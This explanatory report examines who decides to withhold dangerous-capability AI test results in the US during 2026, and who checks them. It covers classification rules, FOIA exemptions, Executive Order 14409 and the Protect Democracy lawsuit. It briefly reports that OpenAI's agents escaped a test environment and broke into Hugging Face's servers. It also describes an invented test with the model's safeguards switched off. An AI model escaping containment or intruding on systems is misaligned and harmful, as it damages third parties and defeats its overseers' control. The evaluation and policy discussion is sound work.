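# Who decides when results of dangerous-capability tests on AI are kept from the public, and who checks them

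## What a dangerous-capability result contains and how it is kept secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Governments also run them, in the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) and in Britain through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers and governments publish some of what they learn and withhold the rest.

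People disagree about who should control the withheld part of a test result. Some would leave it to the security agencies, which know most about attackers. Others want results published by default, with any secrecy having to be justified. A third group accepts that details must often stay secret but wants an outsider to check each decision to withhold them. How sensible each position looks depends on what is being withheld, because a test result has several parts that carry very different risks.

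### One test from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can attack company networks. Its staff build 40 tasks, each a small simulated network with a planted weakness. The model completes a task if it copies a hidden file off a protected machine. Thirty of the tasks would take a skilled professional a few hours, and the other ten would take several days. The staff give the model hacking tools and standard written instructions, switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse such requests, and let it try every task ten times.

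That makes 400 attempts. The model succeeds in 186 of the 300 attempts on the easier tasks (62%) and in 14 of the 100 attempts on the hard ones. Those 14 successes fall on six different tasks. Before the test, the developer decided to treat the model as dangerous if it solved at least half of the hard tasks at least once. The model solved six of the ten, so the verdict is that it has crossed this threshold.

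An attacker can often try again, so a 14% success rate on hard tasks is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task that the model solves one time in ten, that is 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. The same test results could be reported as "14%" or as "threshold crossed", and a reader who sees only one of these doesn't know how worried to be. The reader also needs to know the number of attempts, the difficulty of the tasks, the tools the model had and whether the safeguards were on.

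Tests for biological weapons work differently because evaluators cannot let anyone make a real weapon with the model's help. Instead, they ask the model expert-level questions, or compare how well people do a harmless substitute task with and without its help. The results still contain much the same parts.

### The layers of a result

The table lists those parts, starting with the least sensitive. "Unpatched vulnerabilities" are flaws in real software that its maker has not yet fixed. The planted weaknesses in the example are fake, but a capable model may also come across real ones in the software the testers used to build their network.

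| Layer | What a citizen learns | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place | Somebody looked, and when | Very little | Next to nothing |
| Verdict | Whether the model crossed the danger threshold | Whether to expect stronger attacks | Which model is worth getting hold of |
| Score | How close it came, and how it compares with the last model | How quickly to prepare | Roughly how often an attack might work |
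| Task design | Whether the test was hard enough to mean anything | Which kinds of attack to prepare for first | Which kinds of attack suit the model |
| Prompts and tools | Whether the testers made a serious effort | How to repeat the test | A working set-up to copy |
| Transcripts (the full record of each attempt) | Whether the verdict fits what happened | The exact steps to detect and block | Something close to a recipe, where the attempt succeeded |
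| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Almost nothing useful | What to fix, if the defender hears first | A way in |

In the table, the verdict and the score are findings, and everything from task design down is method. The two ends of the table are easy to decide, because it's hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning that a test took place, or why a citizen would need a list of unfixed flaws. The middle is harder because citizens need some of the method to trust the findings. For example, if nobody outside has seen the tasks, the public has to take the score on trust.

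How much secrecy helps also depends on whether an attacker can run the test. Anyone with some skill can test a model that is on public sale, although its safeguards will interfere. For an unreleased model, the developer's score may be the only evidence of what it can do.

A holder can also keep secret the rules for testing, which are not part of any single result. When the White House kept its 2026 testing framework private, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

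### Who holds a result, and how each holder withholds it

The simplest way for a developer to keep a result secret is not to publish it. The developer decides what goes into its system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards. Where no disclosure law applies, it can leave out a test or never mention the model at all. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that broadly backs the Trump administration's aims on AI, claims that the strongest capabilities in the world are in undisclosed models that only company staff can use. Outsiders can't easily verify that claim. Trade secrecy law also lets a company take action against people who leak or steal commercially valuable information that it has tried to protect. Confidentiality clauses in employment contracts give it similar protection against leaks by staff.

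A government tester can classify a result, but it often doesn't need to. It may have promised the developer confidentiality in exchange for access, or it may just not publish. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The administration also kept its 2026 framework for evaluating AI models from the public. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called that choice "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

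The third kind of holder is an outside evaluator, a company or non-profit that tests a model under contract. It usually signs a non-disclosure agreement, which gives the developer a say over what it may publish in return for access to the model. An evaluator working for a federal agency is also bound by an order President Trump issued on 20 November 2026, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must then obey instructions to withhold communications that the executive considers privileged, or risk losing the contract and future ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) warns that such an instruction does not cancel a congressional subpoena, so a contractor could face penalties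 from either Congress or the executive branch. The firm's summary does not limit the duty to evaluators. Some large developers also sell to the government, and the order could plausibly cover their dealings with government testers.

All three kinds of holder can have the same result at once. If they disagree about secrecy, the one most willing to publish will often decide whether the result becomes public, unless a contract or classification prevents it from publishing.

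### The American test for classification

Classification is the most formal of these means, and it makes unauthorised release punishable. The rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. They still applied in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that oversees classification, described the system as "defined by Executive Order 13526" in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A separate presidential order, which ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data* summarises, told agencies to report whether their policies lead them to classify more than necessary, but it did not change the test for classifying information.

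An official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority", meaning the power to classify something in the first instance.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. Those closest to AI testing cover scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
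4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates can decide to classify information, as can officials to whom they delegate that authority in writing. *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an ExecutiveGov article, cites an Air Force notice that put the number of such officials in the hundreds. Many more people can copy or summarise already classified material, and they must carry its markings over to the new document.

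The classification level is "Confidential" if disclosure is expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the expected damage is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave.

Suppose a government agency had run the invented cyber test. A transcript in which the model breaks into the control software of a power grid would easily meet the standard for classification, since anyone can describe the damage from releasing it. The bare verdict that the model crossed a threshold would be harder to classify, because the official would have to describe some harm from the public's knowing it. The official could argue that a foreign intelligence service would learn which model to steal, but that argument is weaker. Nor does a secret method automatically make the finding secret. Where only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs officials to put that part in a classified addendum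 whenever practicable. But officials may classify a compilation of harmless items if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard. A table of which models can attack which kinds of system might qualify even if each entry on its own would not.

Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and they must use the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level applies. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. So an agency that had wrongly cleared a dangerous model could not lawfully classify the file to hide its mistake.

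Both rules are hard to enforce. The first creates no rights that a court can review, and the official who must act on a significant doubt also decides whether the doubt is significant. The second depends on the official's purpose. If a test result could embarrass an agency and would also be dangerous to publish, the official may classify it because of the danger, and an outsider who suspects the other motive has to show that the official meant to avoid embarrassment. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks the rules can lose his classification authority or his job, but the executive branch itself imposes the penalty.

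### Why a company's own result usually falls outside

When a developer's employees test the developer's own model on its own computers, the result does not meet the second condition, because the government did not produce it and neither owns nor controls it. An official may think the transcript should be secret and may ask the company not to disclose it, but the order gives the official no power to classify it.

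This changes once the government takes part. A federal contractor that produces something it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the agency shares its own verdict on the invented model and that verdict is classified, the developer can't repeat it, but can still publish its own earlier figure of six hard tasks out of ten.

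### The nuclear exception

A different statute governs information about nuclear weapons, and the White House's 2009 order explicitly leaves that statute unchanged. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected category "Restricted Data". The 1954 Act that replaced the 1946 Act is still in force. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Information can fall into the category even if the government does not own or control it. The department's authority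 over Restricted Data extends across the whole government, according to its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even a private person working from public sources, whereas ordinary information is open until an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the doctrine could cover a model's outputs. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from open material. The precedent is weak because the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. Still, a developer that tests its own model for nuclear-weapon knowledge could produce transcripts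 that it may not lawfully share. Sharing only the test's verdict is probably safer, since "the model failed" contains no data about weapon design.

The current rule, the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, softens the doctrine by letting only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy determine, in writing, that information generated privately and outside a government contract is Restricted Data. It also makes the doctrine stricter by forbidding people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or comment on the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data. If a developer published a transcript about bomb design, the physicists best qualified to judge whether the model was right would have to stay silent.

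### Asking for the records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and sue if the agency refuses. Several exemptions could apply to AI test results. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which can include what a developer gave the agency under a promise of confidentiality. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, such as drafts and advice. It protects facts less, so a test score is harder to withhold under it than a memo about how to respond to the score. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says FOIA requests cannot obtain the criteria or results of the new classified benchmarking. That may well be true in practice,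 but the White House's 2026 order has no clause on FOIA, so an agency that refuses a request would have to rely on one of these exemptions. FOIA covers only agency records, so a request cannot obtain a result that never leaves the developer's own servers.

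## How US government test results stopped being published in 2026

Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments of some AI models, so people didn't always need a FOIA request to learn what the US government had found out about a model. The assessments described what the models could do and how they compared with one another. CAISI was the government's main tester of models before release, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. Because CAISI was a civilian agency, it could also share its findings with outside researchers.

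CAISI stopped publishing its assessments at about the time President Trump signed a new executive order on AI security. The later debate often confused three things the government was withholding: the classified tests the order called for, the rules for officials' review of models before release, and CAISI's assessments. The legal position of each is different, and the lawsuit that followed concerned only the review rules.

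### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he had called off an earlier signing, saying he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation. Section 3(c) of the final text reflects that concern by barring anyone from reading the model-testing provisions as authority to require a licence or clearance before a developer releases a model.

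Section 3(a) orders the classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, which also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and other defence officials. The Commerce Department and NIST, CAISI's parent body, are consulted on the design of the process, but the NSA director is not required to consult them on which models qualify.

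Section 3(a) covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not order classified tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers where the agencies think it appropriate. The section neither requires nor forbids agencies to publish an unclassified verdict.

Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can help choose these partners, who get the model early, possibly well before general sale, so that they can strengthen their defences. Confidentiality and non-disclosure terms protect the developer while the government has access. The word "classified" appears in section 3(a) but not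 in section 3(b), a difference that later mattered in court.

In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that the administration was conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the classified tests and the framework.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

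About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. They also said that in May, while the White House was still finishing the order, officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

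The evidence for the halt comes from anonymous sources but is fairly good. In the reply the Journal printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it. She said many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked Cairncross about the halt in a letter of 26 June, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing. The Journal's sources did not say whether anyone had classified the unpublished assessments.

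The halt may have resulted from security concerns, a struggle over who runs the testing, or both. Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could carry out cyberattacks, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that security should count for more when the government evaluates models. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say in the testing, and some were upset because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

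Not all AI companies were pushing for secrecy either. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility, and its representatives talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

A short pause in publication would have been easy to defend. If the NSA was about to decide which kinds of result to classify, CAISI could have published a score in June that the NSA would have classified in August, and could not have taken it back. This argument became weaker once the 60 days had passed, but it may still have applied. The White House announced in August that the voluntary framework was complete, but that does not establish that the classified tests were ready too.

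### A finished framework that only companies could see

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The non-profit Protect Democracy later sued for the framework, and its *Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark from an Axios report.

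The White House briefed AI companies the next day. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before that meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. A company that was not invited would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

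People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. They said a model was covered only if it was closed-source (its developer does not let the public download it), had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. They also said there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). If so, a developer could read the whole framework and still have to ask the government whether its next model was covered.

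The administration's defenders attributed the secrecy to national security and the evolving nature of the document, The Daily Signal reported. The White House also argued that some aspects of the evaluation had to stay secret and that security-related tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

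Security is a strong reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. An attacker seems to have less to gain from knowing how a developer submits a model or how long the review lasts. Neil Chilson drew roughly this distinction between the benchmark and the process. An agency can also publish an evolving document and revise it later, although companies might then spend money complying with rules that soon change.

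CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a company has to release the result of a review, or even say that one took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said so. He called the process "productive" without saying whether the reviewers had found anything dangerous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the president on 9 September to ask for the framework's release. More than two dozen organisations from left and right backed the letter, according to Semafor. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which helped lead the effort, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

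### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already requested the records through FOIA. On 7 August it sent matching requests, with expedited processing, to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington and asked to receive the records by the end of the month.

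The *Complaint* argues that the government's decisions have real force even though the framework is voluntary. Its main example is a directive that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent to Anthropic on 12 June under export-control law. According to Protect Democracy, the directive led to two Anthropic models being suspended worldwide within ninety minutes, and the government then let selected "trusted partners" use one of them again before lifting the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy says the government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. A company left off the list can't find out why, and the public can't rule out favouritism.

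The directive shows why a developer might hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review by a government that has other ways to stop a release. It was not issued under the framework, which was finished seven weeks later, and relied on a different power.

Protect Democracy also argued that it needed the records quickly because officials apply rules the public has not seen each time a developer submits a new model. It contrasted the government's silence with the detailed accounts that OpenAI and outside evaluators published after a July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Those accounts appeared within about six weeks. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI was explaining an attack on another company, while the government was running an ongoing test programme. Still, the accounts show that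 investigators can publish a good deal about a serious cyber incident soon after it happens.

OSTP had released the first 132 pages of records by mid-September. Protect Democracy gave them to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that OSTP had redacted nearly everything of interest. He could learn little more than that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told him that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

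On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. The June order also created GOLD EAGLE, which is a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

ONCD refused on 30 October, writing on behalf of all four agencies that they were withholding every page they had found and could release no part separately. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November and noted that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a website that covers AI lawsuits, describes the letter and the accompanying index.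 Such an index lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it, without revealing the record's contents.

| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified records), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
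| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The most surprising claim is that Exemption 1 covers the framework itself, because a White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a record after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only document by document and at the direction of a senior official. Bot Mutiny quotes ONCD as claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which doesn't exactly match the wording for any of the three classification levels. If the seven pages were already classified when the White House briefed the companies, anyone who was shown them should have had a security clearance.

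The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies and the government share with each other. The Act could plausibly cover messages based on what companies sent to ONCD, but it is less clear how it would cover a framework that officials wrote themselves.

The government claims Exemption 5 for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The claim fits the draft order well, since officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version. It is weaker for the framework, because courts have generally held that the protection for deliberation does not cover a policy an agency has adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework have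 no executive privilege. The government also told Protect Democracy that the draft order was its record on the programme's legal authority, so withholding the draft keeps the public from seeing that reasoning.

The government has a better case for withholding the list of trusted partners. It says it derived the list from confidential customer lists that were submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. Attackers could also use a public list to choose targets, since these organisations get early access to models that may be very good at hacking. Even without the names, the dates on the messages show that officials were identifying partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern the process.

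Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions by 6 November. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so the government has neither released such terms nor claimed an exemption for them.

### What the lawsuit would not release

Protect Democracy's lawsuit would not make any test scores public, even if it won on every point. Its *Complaint* says the group does not seek the classified benchmarks or the threshold for coverage. It also does not ask for CAISI's assessments, and NIST is not a defendant.

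| Material | What it contains | Legal status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks under section 3(a) | Tests of models' hacking ability, the results and the threshold for coverage | The executive order calls for a classified process | Cleared officials, plus developers and researchers where agencies think it appropriate |
| Review framework under section 3(b) | Rules for developers that submit a model | Unclassified according to an official in August, but the government claimed the exemption for classified records in October | Officials and participating companies |
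| CAISI's unpublished assessments | What particular models can do and how they compare | Unknown | CAISI and the agencies it works with |

A good reason for withholding one of these may not apply to the others. Suppose CAISI had compared how well several models answer expert questions about biology. The fact that the order's cyber tests are classified would not justify keeping that comparison secret. If nobody had classified the comparison, the administration could let CAISI publish it without formal declassification. But if CAISI had contributed to the NSA's cyber tests, some of its work could well be classified. Outsiders cannot tell how much of CAISI's unpublished work falls into each group.

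Someone could ask NIST for the assessments under FOIA. NIST would then have to release them or name an exemption. If it claimed Exemption 1, the public would at least learn that the government considers the assessments classified. NIST might instead claim Exemption 4, which would leave it unclear whether they are classified.

### CAISSI in late 2026

By November the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, describes a year of upheaval at the centre, which hired a director in April and lost him within days. The Journal reported in June that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement resigned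 after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Supporters think closer ties to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The reporting arrangement is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice a change while CAISI publishes no assessments, because they have no versions to compare.

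The White House did not answer AP's questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would maintain American leadership in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that such appointments show that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

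Meanwhile, the administration was giving private auditors a larger role. Leading AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the end of September. In early December the Super Intelligence Force met company representatives to discuss next steps, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent board to oversee the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had already asked AP what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators. Companies can also limit what these evaluators see, or stop using them, more easily than they can with a government tester.

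CAISSI has published at least one technical document since AP's report. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a biological attack. The draft covers how to measure uplift and does not assess a particular model. It is still unclear whether CAISSI has resumed publishing assessments of particular models.

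## The case for leaving the decision to security agencies

The White House defended its secrecy in 2026 in a few sentences, mostly through unnamed officials, so the best case for agency control has to come partly from other sources. The fullest official statement of that case is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had used FOIA to request the names of the people behind MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour that the CIA financed from 1953 to 1966. The CIA refused, relying on a statute that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods", and the court sided with the agency.

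Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the CIA director's decisions deserve "great deference" because he is familiar with "the whole picture", as judges are not. The same argument could apply to AI testing, since the NSA knows more than most people about which foreign hackers are active, what they already know and which systems they want to enter. A reporter or a judge usually sees one document and can't tell what an attacker would do with it. An agency that wrongly keeps a result secret can also correct the mistake by releasing it later, but it can't take back a result it has already released.

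Supporters of agency control can make four more specific arguments. All four are good reasons to keep parts of a test result secret, but they justify withholding the verdict itself only under further assumptions.

### A result can help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted the ways in which true information can cause harm. Three of his types apply to AI tests:

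- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Merely learning that something is possible can encourage a capable group to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

Transcripts, working prompts and unpatched vulnerabilities are data hazards, and few people want to publish them. Task design can be a data hazard too. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that attackers could use detailed hacking benchmarks to evaluate or improve their own systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, although it harshly criticizes the White House, also says officials should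 hold back details that could help someone launch an AI-powered cyberattack.

Scores are more of an attention hazard. Suppose there are 20 ways to use a model against a power company, only one works well, and an attacker can investigate only two. If he chooses at random, he has a 10% chance of finding the one that works well. A published table of scores for each type of attack could lead him to it. CIA director Stansfield Turner described a similar worry in an affidavit, saying the agency had hidden its role in MKULTRA so that hostile countries would not take an interest in the same research.

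The verdict alone could only be an idea hazard or an attention hazard. It would do much harm only if attackers doubted that a model could do this or were looking elsewhere, and if they also had some way to get the model or build a similar one. They would not learn from the verdict how capable a model has to be to count as dangerous, because the government's threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

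Attackers often already know about a capability because the developer has announced it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a scheme to use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. It named partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft and pledged up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a public hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

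After the senator's remark, attackers would have learned very little from the NSA confirming that Mythos was good at hacking. A careful official finding might even have been less alarming than the remark. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an anonymous official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment.

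Bostrom would not fully accept this reply, because he thinks further discussion of a public idea can still make it more prominent. But he also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. If an agency published only its reassuring verdicts, people would soon learn that silence meant an alarming one. To prevent that, it would have to withhold the reassuring verdicts too. The argument for withholding a verdict is therefore strongest for a model that the developer hasn't announced.

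### Harmless pieces can add up

The second argument, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, is that pieces of information that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In the MKULTRA case, the CIA had released the grant proposals and contracts and the names of 59 institutions that agreed to disclosure, but withheld the names of 21 others. Although a university's name is hardly dangerous by itself, the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA keep the names secret because someone who knew about a research project and learned where it took place could often work out who had done it. The court noted that foreign intelligence services are good at this kind of deduction.

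In a hypothetical AI version, an agency reports that a model found a serious flaw in industrial control software during the first week of March. The developer's system card lists the four products on the test network. By May, three of the four makers have issued security fixes. None of these disclosures is dangerous on its own, but together they give an attacker good reason to search the fourth product for the flaw.

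This argument could apply to any layer, including the fact that a test took place. It is also the best reason for leaving the decision to the agency, rather than just keeping more things secret, because an outsider who sees one piece can't judge what it would add to the others. The agency may be unable to explain the danger because, as the court observed, an explanation can itself give a foreign intelligence service useful information.

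Anyone extending the argument to a bare verdict, such as "the model crossed the threshold", would have to say which other pieces of information would combine with it and what they would reveal. In the invented case, the date, the type of software and the product list lead people to the flaw. Publishing only the verdict would not have helped anyone find it.

The main weakness of the argument is that it has no clear limit. Almost any fact might matter when combined with another, and an outsider can't rule this out without knowing all the others. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but says people usually offer it as an argument. Charles Davis, who had studied government secrecy for twenty years, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for the government to use it to justify withholding information.

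Justice Thurgood Marshall saw much the same problem in the MKULTRA case. He agreed with the outcome but called the class of information that the majority let the CIA withhold "boundless". He wrote that, under the majority's reading, the agency did not even have to assert that disclosure would affect national security.

One way to limit the argument is to make the agency name the other pieces of information and what someone could conclude from them, at least to a reviewer with a security clearance. The CIA could have done this, since it said that the project and the institution together would often identify the researcher. An agency that can't describe any such combination for a test verdict has only a general worry about releasing it.

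### Developers may tell more to a tester who keeps quiet

Developers submit models under the 2026 order voluntarily, so what the government learns depends heavily on what they choose to show it. Under their agreements with CAISI, companies have supplied unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, and newer agreements allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A company that expected the results to become public might submit a less dangerous version or not disclose weaknesses its own staff had found, and the agency would then know less about the models that worry it most.

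Intelligence officials have long made this argument. Allen Dulles, who later ran the CIA, told Congress in 1947 that even Americans who freely supplied information would "close up like a clam" unless the government kept it secure. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on his testimony and added that even a small chance of a court ordering disclosure could have that effect, because sources might not trust judges to understand the risks sources take.

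The argument is strongest for material a developer hands over in confidence, such as its tools, the transcripts and details of how the model works. It would justify withholding the verdict only if developers feared publication enough to avoid testing and the government had no other way to get access to their models. That fear is plausible. Protect Democracy's complaint says that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing share offerings that could be among the largest in history, and neither would welcome an official statement just beforehand that its new model was dangerous.

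But developers have worked with CAISI even though it publishes assessments, which suggests that they don't need complete secrecy. By the time it signed the newer agreements, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and it was still publishing. AI developers had praised its work, according to the Journal article in the Hindustan Times. This evidence is not conclusive, because CAISI may have published less about models it received in confidence than about models already on sale.

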